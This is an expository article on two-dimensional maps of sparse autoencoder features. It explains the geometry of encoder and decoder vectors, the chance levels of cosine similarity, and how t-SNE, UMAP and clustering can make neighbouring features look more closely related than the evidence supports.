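# Two-dimensional maps of neural network features, and what a feature's neighbours do and do not show

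## Features, their directions and their neighbours

A feature map is a two-dimensional plot of the patterns, called features, that an interpretability method has found inside a neural network. Each point stands for one feature, and a projection algorithm places the points so that features with similar directions in the network's internal space should land close together. Hussein, Raval and colleagues published such a map in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), using 16,384 features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of feature dictionaries for Google's Gemma language models. They coloured the points by cluster, had a language model label each cluster, and presented the plot as showing which features the model uses and how they group. Someone who sees a patch of points labelled as programming will probably conclude that its features mean similar things or do similar work.

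Concluding that two features share a meaning or function because they are close together on the map takes two inferences. The first is that their directions inside the network are also close, and the second is that features with close directions share a meaning or function. Whether either inference is safe depends on what a feature's direction is and on what counts as close for two directions.

### Activation vectors and superposition

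A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has an activation vector for the current token, which is a list of numbers, often a few thousand of them. The vector can be pictured as a point, or an arrow from the origin, in a space with one dimension for each number.

The individual numbers in an activation vector seldom have a clear meaning on their own. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) start instead from two hypotheses in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction, and the activation vector extends further along that direction when the concept is present. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use almost perpendicular directions to represent more concepts than they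 have dimensions.

A space of 2,000 dimensions has room for only 2,000 exactly perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. One can draw more than 400 million directions at random in that space before expecting any pair to have a cosine above 0.2 or below -0.2 (a cosine of 0 means perpendicular, 1 means identical). *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) derives an upper limit on the number of nearly perpendicular vectors from the surface area of a sphere. Each vector is surrounded by a cap on the sphere, with a radius of half the smallest permitted angle. The caps cannot overlap, so only a limited number fit.

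When directions overlap, a concept that is present also produces a small value along the directions of many others. This interference does little harm as long as few concepts are present at once, which is usually the case in text. A passage about bridges, for example, is rarely also about immunology and Python errors.

### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to undo this packing. It learns a long list of features, its dictionary, and rebuilds each activation vector from a handful of them. For an activation vector $x$, the first half of the autoencoder computes how active each feature $i$ is:

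$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the feature's encoder vector, $b_i$ is a number that sets its threshold, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The second half adds up the contributions:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ is the sum of a fixed bias $b$ and, for every active feature, its activation times its decoder vector $d_i$. Training adjusts all of these quantities to make $\hat{x}$ close to $x$, while a penalty on the activations pushes most of them to zero. Instead of a penalty, some designs keep only the $k$ largest activations for each input.

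Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. Up to 35% of the variance was therefore outside the dictionary, and no map of its features can show it. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. A dead feature still has a decoder vector, so it has neighbours and would appear on any map that did not filter it out.

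### What switches a feature on and what it adds

The two formulas give every feature two directions. The encoder vector and the threshold determine when the feature is active, and the decoder vector is what the feature adds when it is active. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) describe the encoder as reading from the activation vector and the decoder as writing into it, and they treat a feature as the pair. They note that most earlier work identified a feature with its decoder vector alone. Feature maps also usually represent each feature by its decoder vector alone.

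A feature's encoder and decoder vectors can differ because measuring along the decoder vector also picks up other features whose directions overlap with it. Take two features in a plane with decoder vectors $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and an input that contains only the first, $x = (1, 0)$. If the second feature used its decoder vector as a detector, it would compute $d_2 \cdot x = 0.6$ and activate for a concept that is absent. The encoder vector $(0, 1.25)$ avoids this error because it gives 0 for the first feature's direction and exactly 1 for the second's, but it points 37 degrees away from $d_2$. A higher threshold would also prevent the false activation, but the feature would then stay inactive when its concept is only weakly present.

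Trained dictionaries have gaps of this size and larger. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) found a mean cosine of 0.57 between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors, an angle of about 55 degrees. They had set the two vectors parallel before training, so training produced the gap. Their dictionary of 9,216 features is a somewhat unusual case because it described text embeddings (single vectors that each summarise a whole text) of machine-learning abstracts. For dictionaries of the inner layers of language models, Liu and Deng report a mean cosine of roughly 0.8 for Gemma-2-9B, falling to about 0.55 in its early layers, and clearly lower values for Llama-3.1-8B. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured median angles between 24 and 50 degrees across several families of dictionaries.

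The cause of the gap is less settled than its existence. O'Neill and colleagues attribute it to interference, as in the example above. Consistent with this, they find that features with a very similar neighbour tend to have encoder and decoder vectors further apart, though the correlation is slight. Zhang and Wang instead attribute the gap to activation vectors clustering around a common mean direction. A feature whose encoder vector aligned with that mean would fire on nearly everything, so sparsity forces encoder vectors to be almost perpendicular to it. Their own measurements make this explanation look insufficient, because decoder vectors are also almost perpendicular to the mean (medians of 90 to 94 degrees, against 88 to 93 for encoders), so the constraint can explain little of the gap between the two.

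The usual way to label a feature, which Hussein and colleagues describe, is to collect the texts on which it is active and ask a language model what they have in common. The label therefore depends on the feature's encoder, while its position on a map of decoder vectors depends on its decoder. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how badly the two can be mismatched. A dictionary may learn a decoder vector in exactly the right place, so that a comparison of decoder vectors would count the feature as found, even though the feature is almost never active because other features outcompete it at the encoder.

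### Cosine similarity and its chance level

The length of a decoder vector is largely a matter of convention, because doubling $d_i$ and halving $f_i$ leaves the rebuilt activation unchanged. Researchers therefore compare directions by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For vectors scaled to length one, the squared distance between them equals $2 - 2\cos(u, v)$, so ranking from highest to lowest cosine similarity gives the same order as ranking from nearest to farthest. A feature's neighbourhood is the set of features whose decoder vectors have the highest cosine similarity with its own.

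A cosine between two directions is hard to interpret without knowing what to expect by chance, and in high dimensions two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. If one direction is taken as the north pole, its cosine with a random unit vector is that vector's coordinate along the polar axis. The squares of the vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages $1/d$. The cosine therefore has mean 0, variance $1/d$ and a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the equivalent statement that most of a high-dimensional sphere's area lies near the equator, whichever point is chosen as the pole. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, made this folklore result precise and also worked out how the smallest and largest angles among many random vectors behave.

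For $d = 2{,}000$, the cosine between two random directions has a variance of 0.0005 and a standard deviation of about 0.022. A cosine of 0.3 is more than 13 standard deviations above zero, and the probability that two random directions reach it is below one in $10^{39}$. Neighbours are chosen as the closest of thousands, so chance alone would make their cosines slightly higher than a random pair's. Among 16,384 random directions in 2,000 dimensions, a typical vector's nearest neighbour would have a cosine of about 0.09, and the closest pair would reach about 0.13.

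So a cosine of 0.3 is far above chance, but it corresponds to an angle of more than 72 degrees, which is much nearer to perpendicular than to parallel. Only 9% of the squared length of one vector lies along the other. Neighbour lists rank features by relative closeness, so even the first entry can be this far away. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), which compares dictionaries of different sizes for the language model GPT-2, shows an example in which the nearest features have cosines of only about 0.3.

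The chance level also assumes that directions are spread evenly over the sphere, but training doesn't require this. Zhang and Wang found that 95% of a model's activation vectors typically fit into between 1% and 33% of the sphere's surface. Features learned from such unevenly spread data may overlap for reasons unrelated to their meanings. A cosine of 0.3 rules out a coincidence between random directions, but it doesn't show why the features overlap.

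### Three senses of "similar"

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, separate several things that people mean when they call two features the same. The features may have the same direction, so that they add the same thing to the activation vector. They may be active on the same inputs. Or they may have the same effect on the network's output, so that removing either one changes what the model produces in the same way. (Agreement between written labels is a further notion, which Suvorikova and colleagues leave aside.)

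Two features could have similar directions without being active on the same inputs, or the reverse. For example, a dictionary could hold one feature for bridges in English text and another for bridges in French, with identical decoder vectors and no inputs in common. It could also hold one feature for suspension bridges and another for San Francisco, both active at every mention of the Golden Gate Bridge but with unrelated directions.

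In practice, features with very close directions often activate similarly. For pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* reports an R² of 0.87 between decoder cosine and similarity of activation. However, this result comes from two small GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features, and it does not cover cosines around 0.3.

Two features can have similar directions and activations but different labels. O'Neill and colleagues compared a dictionary for astronomy abstracts with one for machine-learning abstracts and found ten pairs of features with decoder cosines above 0.95, an average activation similarity of 0.91, and little overlap in meaning. In one pair, the astronomy feature was for substructure in dark matter and galaxies, and the machine-learning feature was for subgraphs and their representations. Perhaps both features respond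 to something general about parts within wholes, and their labels are too narrow because each was based on abstracts from a single field.

Effect on the output is the hardest of the three to determine, because it depends on everything the later layers do. Researchers measure it by intervening while the model runs, either setting a feature's activation to zero (ablation) or forcing it to some chosen value (steering). Templeton and colleagues ablated features while the model completed a short text in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by the words "John feels". A feature for wanting to be alone ranked first both by average activation and by its effect on the choice of "sad" over "happy". The next most active features responded to the word "be" in phrases such as "want to be" and to the word "alone", whereas the next most influential was a feature for sadness.

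The size of a feature's contribution is also a poor guide to its effect. Liu and Deng ablated features whose decoder vectors point towards a coherent group of output tokens. This shifted the model's score for the group's top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Ablating a feature that had no such group, but was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of nearly the same length, shifted that score by 0.02 to 0.13. The choice of token favours the first set of features but cannot fully explain the difference, because ablating the first set also changed the model's whole distribution over next tokens far more.

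Separating the three senses lets us test the visitor's two inferences. The first, from page to direction, is that points close together on the map have decoder vectors with a high cosine similarity. This depends only on the projection, so we can check it without running the language model. The second, from direction to function, is that features with a high decoder cosine similarity are active on the same inputs, or that they have the same effect on the output. These are separate claims that need separate evidence. Templeton and colleagues write that distance between decoder vectors "maps roughly onto relatedness in concept space". They support this with the texts on which neighbouring features are active, which is evidence about shared inputs. Only interventions on those neighbours could show whether they also affect the model's output in the same way.

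## How a two-dimensional feature map is built

Researchers build most published feature maps in the same way. They choose one or more dictionaries, drop the dead features, scale the decoder vectors to equal length and find each feature's nearest neighbours. They then place the features in two dimensions with a projection algorithm, usually t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) or UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection). Finally, a clustering algorithm determines the colours and a language model writes the names. Every step involves choices that can change the map even when the network and its features stay the same.

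### Selecting and scaling the features

A map can show one dictionary or several. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) put three dictionaries, with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features, on a single map. All three describe the same activation vectors from a small one-layer language model, so their decoder vectors can be compared directly. The map was meant to show feature splitting, in which several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace one broad feature in a smaller one.

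If all three dictionaries have learned the same direction, it appears three times on the combined map, and each copy has the other two among its nearest neighbours. Some tight clusters may therefore be copies of the same feature rather than related but distinct features. The largest dictionary supplies 78% of the points, so it largely determines how the map looks.

Dropping the dead features can remove most of a dictionary, as it did with the largest one that Templeton and colleagues trained. How many features count as dead depends on how much data researchers check. Templeton and colleagues used ten million tokens, whereas Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, used 100,000 positions to test features from two models of gene activity in single cells. A feature that is active once in a million positions would almost certainly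 be active at least once in the longer test, but would have only about a 10% chance of being active in the shorter one. Larger dictionaries tend to add features for rarer concepts, so a short test can remove a map's finest detail.

The decoder vectors then need to be scaled to the same length, unless training has already done this. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that detect suicidal ideation in text, normalised the vectors before applying UMAP. Without normalisation, a map that uses straight-line distance could place unrelated features closer together than features with identical directions. For example, two vectors that point the same way but have lengths 1 and 3 are 2 units apart, while two perpendicular vectors of length 1 are only 1.41 units apart.

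### Distances and neighbour lists

The usual distance between decoder vectors is cosine distance, $1 - \cos(u, v)$. Straight-line distance gives the same neighbours when the vectors have equal length. A distance based on something other than the decoder vectors changes the meaning of the map. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), a study of a transformer trained on recordings of brain activity, places features by their activations across experimental trials, so neighbours on its map have similar activation patterns, regardless of their decoder vectors' directions.

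Before it places any points, UMAP discards all distances except those from each feature to its $k$ nearest neighbours, where the researcher chooses $k$. With 16,384 features and $k = 15$, it keeps at most 245,760 of the 134 million pairs, or less than 0.2%. It also searches for neighbours approximately to save time, so it may miss some of them.

A small $k$ tends to break the map into many small islands, while a large $k$ averages away fine detail. *UMAP* (2018), the paper that introduced the method, gives an example with points drawn uniformly at random from a cube. The data have no clusters, but the projection shows apparent structure when $k$ is small.

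### How t-SNE places the points

van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced t-SNE as an improvement on an earlier method that crowded points together in the centre of the map. The algorithm first converts distances between the original vectors into affinities, which express how strongly one point counts as a neighbour of another. For decoder vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$, the affinity of $j$ as seen from $i$ is

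$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{l \neq i} \exp\left(-\lVert x_i - x_l \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

The affinities from each point add up to 1, and $\sigma_i$ determines how quickly they fall with distance. The researcher chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count for each point. The algorithm then adjusts $\sigma_i$ until the entropy of the affinities, a measure of how widely they are spread, equals the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity. A point with equal affinity to 20 neighbours and none to the rest would have a perplexity of exactly 20. Features in sparse regions get a larger $\sigma_i$ than those in dense regions, so all features have the same effective number of neighbours.

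The view from $i$ and the view from $j$ usually differ, so t-SNE averages them and divides by the number of points $n$:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

A feature that is not among any other feature's neighbours still has a total affinity of $1/2n$, so the objective pulls it towards at least one other point on the map, however isolated its direction is.

For points $y_i$ and $y_j$ on the page, t-SNE uses a different curve:

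$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \lVert y_k - y_l \rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

This curve has a heavy tail, meaning it falls slowly at long distances. A bell curve with $\sigma = 1$ drops to a hundredth of its peak at a distance of about 3, but the heavy-tailed curve only drops that far at about 10. Pairs with a low affinity can therefore spread much further apart on the page than in the original space. This relieves the crowding, but it also stretches moderate differences into wide gaps.

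The algorithm then moves the points to make the two sets of affinities match, by minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Because each term in the loss carries a factor of $p_{ij}$, separating true neighbours (high $p$, low $q$) incurs a large penalty, while placing two unrelated features side by side (low $p$, high $q$) incurs almost none directly. The penalty for the second error is mainly indirect, since the $q_{ij}$ sum to 1 and a high value for one pair leaves less for the others. Adjacent points on a t-SNE map may therefore represent unrelated features.

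### How UMAP weights and places neighbours

UMAP begins with the list of $k$ nearest neighbours and gives each one an edge weight between 0 and 1. If neighbour $j$ is at distance $d_{ij}$ from feature $i$, the weight is

$$w_{i \to j} = \exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij} - \rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the distance from the feature to its nearest neighbour (ignoring exact duplicates). The algorithm sets $\sigma_i$ so that the feature's $k$ weights sum to $\log_2 k$, a target UMAP's developers chose by experiment.

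Suppose that $k = 3$ and a feature has neighbours at cosine similarities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their cosine distances are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, so $\rho = 0.4$. Subtracting it leaves 0, 0.3 and 0.5. The weights must sum to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$, and the nearest neighbour contributes $\exp(0) = 1$, which means that

$$\exp(-0.3/\sigma) + \exp(-0.5/\sigma) \approx 0.585$$

The solution is $\sigma \approx 0.31$, and the three weights are about 1, 0.38 and 0.20.

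The nearest neighbour would have received a weight of 1 at any distance, because the formula subtracts $\rho$. The other weights depend only on how the remaining distances compare with one another, because $\sigma$ adjusts to their scale. A feature with much weaker neighbours can therefore have exactly the same weights:

| | Cosine similarities | Cosine distances | $\rho$ | $\sigma$ | Edge weights |
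|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature with a close neighbour | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.31 | 1, 0.38, 0.20 |
| Feature without one | 0.12, 0.06, 0.02 | 0.88, 0.94, 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 1, 0.38, 0.20 |

Among 16,384 random directions in 2,000 dimensions, the nearest to any given direction has a cosine of about 0.09 with it. A feature whose nearest neighbour has a cosine of 0.12 is barely closer to it than chance would produce, but UMAP still connects the two with an edge of full strength.

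The algorithm next combines the weights in the two directions, as $w_{ij} = w_{i \to j} + w_{j \to i} - w_{i \to j}\, w_{j \to i}$. In the example, if the weight from the third neighbour back to the original feature is 0.5, the combined weight is 0.60. If the original feature is not among that neighbour's nearest three, the weight stays at 0.20. The edge to the nearest neighbour keeps its weight of 1 in either case, so a one-sided relation can have as much weight as a mutual one.

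To lay out the points, UMAP defines a similarity on the page, $\phi_{ij} = 1/(1 + a\lVert y_i - y_j \rVert^{2b})$, and seeks positions that minimise

$$-\sum_{i<j} \left[\, w_{ij} \log \phi_{ij} + (1 - w_{ij}) \log (1 - \phi_{ij}) \,\right]$$

The first term pulls neighbours together and the second pushes other pairs apart. The constants $a$ and $b$ follow from a setting called min-dist, which controls how tightly points can pack together. *UMAP* describes min-dist as an essentially aesthetic choice. For the same neighbour graph, a low value gives dense clumps and a high value gives looser ones.

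Computing the repulsion between all pairs would take too long, so the software samples it. Each time it pulls two neighbours together, it pushes one of them away from a few randomly chosen points. This changes the objective. According to *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022), the sampled version has about $m \log(k)/n$ of the repulsion in the stated formula, where $m$ is the number of random points per pull, $k$ is the number of neighbours per point and $n$ is the total number of points. With $m = 5$, $k = 15$ and 16,384 features, that is about a thousandth.

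Weaker repulsion makes the exact edge weights less important. With a repulsion of strength $c$, the target page similarity for a pair with edge weight $w$ is $w/(w + c)$. If $c$ is about 0.001, the weights of 1, 0.38 and 0.20 in the example all give targets above 0.99, while a pair without an edge has a target of 0. The layout process therefore pulls all listed neighbours close together, almost regardless of how near they originally were. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) inverted the positive weights for one dataset, making weak edges strong and strong edges weak, and found that the targets hardly changed.

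The weights can still matter when a feature's neighbours belong in different parts of the map, because the feature cannot sit next to all of them. The software pulls the feature toward each neighbour in proportion to the weight of the edge between them, so the feature is more likely to end up near the neighbour with weight 1 than near the one with weight 0.20.

### Gaps, areas and orientation

Two clusters can be far apart on the map even if their directions are not especially far apart. Both methods respond to differences between distances and ignore a constant added to all of them. In t-SNE, adding the same amount to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and denominator of $p_{j|i}$ by the same factor, which cancels. In UMAP, subtracting $\rho$ removes a constant added to every distance. A dictionary with well-separated groups and one with barely distinguishable groups can therefore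 produce the same picture. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this fact in its proofs about distortion.

In UMAP, two groups with no edges between them do not attract each other. Repulsion pushes them apart, but it weakens quickly with distance. By the force formula in *UMAP*, the repulsion between two points is about 800 times weaker at a distance of 20 than at a distance of 2. The groups' final positions therefore depend heavily on their starting positions, on the sampling and on when the algorithm stops. The software usually takes the starting positions from the overall shape of the neighbour graph, so the arrangement of the groups may not be entirely arbitrary, but it is too weakly constrained to treat as a measurement.

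The choice of method also affects how much white space a map has. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* that UMAP pulls neighbours together more strongly than t-SNE, which makes its clusters more compact. They projected vectors for 485,900 paragraphs from Simple English Wikipedia with both methods. UMAP showed larger, clearly separated topics, while t-SNE emphasised subtopics, such as individual countries within a larger group about countries. A reader counting clusters would get different answers from the two maps, though neither is wrong about the paragraphs.

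A cluster's area reflects how many features it contains more than how varied their directions are. Each feature has its own $\sigma_i$, which shrinks distances in loose groups and stretches them in tight ones. A group of 100 features with pairwise cosines around 0.8 could therefore cover about the same area as a group of 100 with cosines around 0.3, even though the second group is far more diverse.

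Both objectives depend only on distances between points, so rotating or reflecting the whole map leaves their values unchanged. Whether a cluster is at the top of the map or to the left of another cluster therefore has no meaning, and de Bodt and colleagues recommend removing the axis labels and tick marks. UMAP's random sampling makes each run somewhat different, so others can reproduce a map only if researchers report the software version and settings.

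### Clusters and their labels

HDBSCAN, a common choice for the clustering step, finds regions where points are dense. It first measures the distance from each point to a near neighbour, for example its fifth nearest, which is short in dense regions and long in sparse ones. It then treats any two points as at least as far apart as the larger of their two neighbour distances, so that a few stray points cannot link separate dense groups. As the algorithm lowers the distance at which points count as connected, the data break into smaller groups. HDBSCAN keeps the groups that persist over a wide range of distances and marks the remaining points as noise. The researcher sets the minimum cluster size, and a lower minimum usually gives more clusters.

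Researchers can run HDBSCAN on the original decoder vectors or on the projected points. The original vectors are free of projection errors, but most are nearly perpendicular to one another, so density may vary too little to separate many groups. The projected points separate more easily because UMAP has already packed neighbours together. *Beyond Black Boxes* clusters the projected points.

Clustering the projected points makes the colours match the islands because both come from the same layout, including any mistakes in it. The match is therefore not independent confirmation of the clusters. De Bodt and colleagues advise against using clusters found in two dimensions for further analysis. They coloured their own Wikipedia map with such clusters, but only to annotate what the map shows. Clustering a projection to 5–10 dimensions has given promising results, though they think it needs more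 validation.

To name the clusters on a map, a language model usually describes each feature, and then a model summarises the descriptions within each cluster. Mistakes in the feature descriptions carry over to the cluster names. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (2025) identifies the quality of these descriptions as a key limitation of its maps. A name such as "technical writing" may also be accurate but uninformative because it fits neighbouring clusters equally well. The labelling model can't check for this unless it is also given features from outside the cluster.

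Normally, the layout doesn't use the labels, so a cluster with a coherent name is some evidence that direction and meaning are related. A map whose layout is determined by the labels doesn't provide this evidence. For example, Kendiukhov made additional maps that place features close together when their biological annotations share terms, so neighbours on those maps have related annotations by design.

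### Neighbourhood maps, graph layouts and projection in two stages

A map can also show just the neighbourhood of a single feature. Templeton and colleagues drew several such maps, including one for a Golden Gate Bridge feature, using features from all three of their dictionaries. A neighbourhood map is easier to read than a plot of millions of points, but it includes only features whose directions resemble that of the central feature. This selection makes the features resemble one another too. If two features each have a cosine of 0.5 with the centre and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is about $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, which is far above chance. UMAP's approximations can also give poor layouts for maps with fewer than about 500 points.

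Kendiukhov stopped basing the main maps on decoder directions because UMAP had turned the decoder vectors into structureless clouds. He attributes this to the vectors being almost perpendicular, with a mean cosine of 0.0007. That average is weak evidence, since positive and negative cosines cancel and UMAP uses only each feature's nearest neighbours. In Geneformer, the larger of the two models, the mean absolute cosine was 0.033 to 0.040, compared with about 0.024 expected for random directions in its 1,152 dimensions. The vectors therefore overlap somewhat more than chance predicts, but neither average shows how close the nearest neighbours are.

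His replacement links features by co-activation. For features $i$ and $j$, he calculated the pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \log_2 \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

The numerator is how often both features are active together, and the denominator is how often that would happen if they were independent. A PMI of 3 means that they are active together eight times as often as they would be by chance. After finding groups of strongly linked features, he arranged them with a layout algorithm that pulls linked points together. The result can look much like a UMAP plot, but closeness on it reflects how often features are active on the same inputs, not whether their directions are similar.

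Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, changed both the distance and the projection. She studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, with a variant of the sparse autoencoder called a group crosscoder. From the activation vector for one image, it rebuilds the vectors for 32 versions of that image, made from 16 rotations with and without a reflection. Each decoder vector therefore has 32 blocks, one for each version, and rearranging the blocks has the effect of rotating or reflecting the feature. Gorton defined the similarity of two features as their highest cosine under any of these rearrangements:

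$$S_{ij} = \max_{g} \cos\left(f_i,\, g(f_j)\right)$$

Two detectors for the same curve at different angles can have an ordinary cosine similarity near zero but count as almost identical under this measure. Taking the highest of 32 values also raises the similarity that unrelated features reach by chance, so a given score is weaker evidence that two features are related than the same score from a single comparison.

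Gorton then used UMAP twice, first to project the features to four dimensions and then, using cosine similarity, to project the result to two. For comparison, she applied the same two stages to an ordinary sparse autoencoder, with plain cosine similarity in both stages. Four dimensions leave more room to keep neighbours together, but the second stage uses only the four-dimensional layout, so it cannot recover neighbours lost in the first stage or tell false neighbours from real ones. Using cosine similarity in the second stage could also distort the map. UMAP's objective depends only on distances between points, so shifting the whole four-dimensional layout would not affect it. But cospine similarity depends on where the origin is, so the same shift could change which features count as neighbours in the final projection.

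## What researchers have read from maps of trained models

Researchers who publish feature maps usually report that neighbouring features have related meanings. Most reach this conclusion by picking a region of the map, reading the texts on which its features are active, and judging whether the texts have something in common. Few have measured the relation across a whole dictionary or compared it with what chance would produce.

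### Base64 and feature splitting in a one-layer model

While reading through their features, Bricken and colleagues had noticed that some contexts had several features each. They drew their map of three dictionaries to find out whether the features in each group also had similar decoder vectors. The map showed tight clusters for Arabic script, base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols) and many other contexts. They took this as confirmation that similar features have small angles between their decoder vectors.

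The base64 features are the best-documented case of feature splitting. The dictionary with 512 features has one base64 feature, which seems to be active on every token of a base64 string. The dictionary with 4,096 features has three, which together seem to cover the original feature's activations, and the dictionary with 16,384 has many more.

In the middle dictionary, one of the three features is active mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. Bricken and colleagues compared their logit weights, which measure how strongly a feature raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. The two features raise the scores of nearly the same tokens, except that the digit feature has much lower weights for digits. This is probably because of the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. It would have merged two adjacent digits into one token, so a single-digit token is never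 followed by another digit, while a letter can be followed by one.

The third feature had no obvious rule. The first clue was that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. Bricken and colleagues then decoded the texts that most activated each feature, and found stretches of ordinary ASCII text in those for the third feature but not in those for the letter and digit features. A person or language model labelling the features from the encoded strings would probably have called all three "base64".

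This case is stronger than most because it includes evidence about outputs as well as inputs. But we can infer little about larger models from the similar predictions of the letter and digit features. In a one-layer model, a feature's decoder vector reaches the output through almost entirely linear steps, so two features with close directions will almost inevitably have similar logit weights. In a deeper model, later layers could make the two features' effects on the output differ.

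Bricken and colleagues linked features about technical writing across the three dictionaries when the features' activations overlapped strongly, without using the decoder vectors. The links did not form a tree, because features merged as well as split from one dictionary to the next. The narrower features also made narrower predictions, so features that descend from the same broad feature can have usefully different effects. For example, a feature for "the" in mathematical prose favours words such as "denominator" and "theorem", while a feature in the largest dictionary for "the" in machine-learning text favours "dataset" and "classifier".

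Clusters like these might reflect the training text rather than anything the model has learned. Base64 tokens occur near other base64 tokens regardless of what the model does. To test this, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in the model and trained a new dictionary on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the new features were active on just one token, such as "span" or "file". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts such as code or LaTeX, and the researchers could not find convincing interpretations for them. They concluded that training gives the activation vectors a richer structure than the text alone would.

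However, the control covers only individual features. Features that are active on arbitrary parts of LaTeX documents could still have similar decoder vectors and form a LaTeX cluster on a map. To find out how much of the clustering depends on training, researchers would need to compare the two dictionaries' neighbourhoods as well as their features.

### Neighbourhoods around a chosen feature

Templeton and colleagues chose features of interest in Claude 3 Sonnet and used cosine similarity to find the closest decoder vectors across all three of their dictionaries. UMAP then determined only how the features in a neighbourhood were arranged on the page, not which features belonged to it.

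The features closest to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge are for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County are further away, and features for tourist attractions elsewhere, including the Médoc wine region in France and the Isle of Skye in Scotland, are further still.

The neighbourhood of an immunology feature has several distinct clusters. One is about weakened immune systems. Features for particular diseases, and then for organ systems, lie in one direction from it, and features for antibodies and vaccines lie in another. A separate cluster at the bottom of the map is about immunity in legal and social contexts. The neighbourhood of a feature for inner conflict has no clean clusters, but features for balancing trade-offs are near those for conflicts between principles and relatively far from those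 for guilt and emotional struggle.

The features in these examples are related in different ways. Alcatraz is physically close to the Golden Gate Bridge, whereas the Isle of Skye is only another tourist sight. Legal immunity shares a word and an abstract idea with immunology, but hardly any subject matter. If any of these links counts as being related, it is hard to say in advance which features would have been evidence against the claim that neighbours are related.

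Chance is very unlikely to explain why Alcatraz appears in the neighbourhood, since very few of the millions of features in these dictionaries can be about San Francisco. Chance is harder to rule out in the outer parts of a neighbourhood, where the links are looser and a reader who can see both labels may find a link between almost any pair. A better test would mix the labels of real neighbours with those of randomly chosen features and ask someone who doesn't know which is which to pick out the neighbours. Templeton and colleagues report no such test. Bricken and colleagues did use a blinded annotator, but to score how interpretable individual features and neurons were.

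The same maps show feature splitting on a larger scale. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. These counts are roughly proportional to the sizes of the dictionaries. After removing dead features, the three dictionaries have roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million features, so if every topic kept the same share of the total, one feature would become about 2.7 and then 11.4. A count of eleven is therefore not by itself a sign that San Francisco is especially important to the model, though one example can't show whether topics generally grow in proportion to dictionary size.

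Larger dictionaries also add features with no obvious predecessor in smaller ones. The Golden Gate Bridge neighbourhood includes a group of earthquake features from the two larger dictionaries. The smallest dictionary has no equivalent in that neighbourhood, and its nearest features seem unrelated to earthquakes. The rarity of the concept may be part of the reason. Templeton and colleagues found that, for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, dictionaries are more likely to have features for concepts that are common in the training text, and larger dictionaries include rarer concepts.

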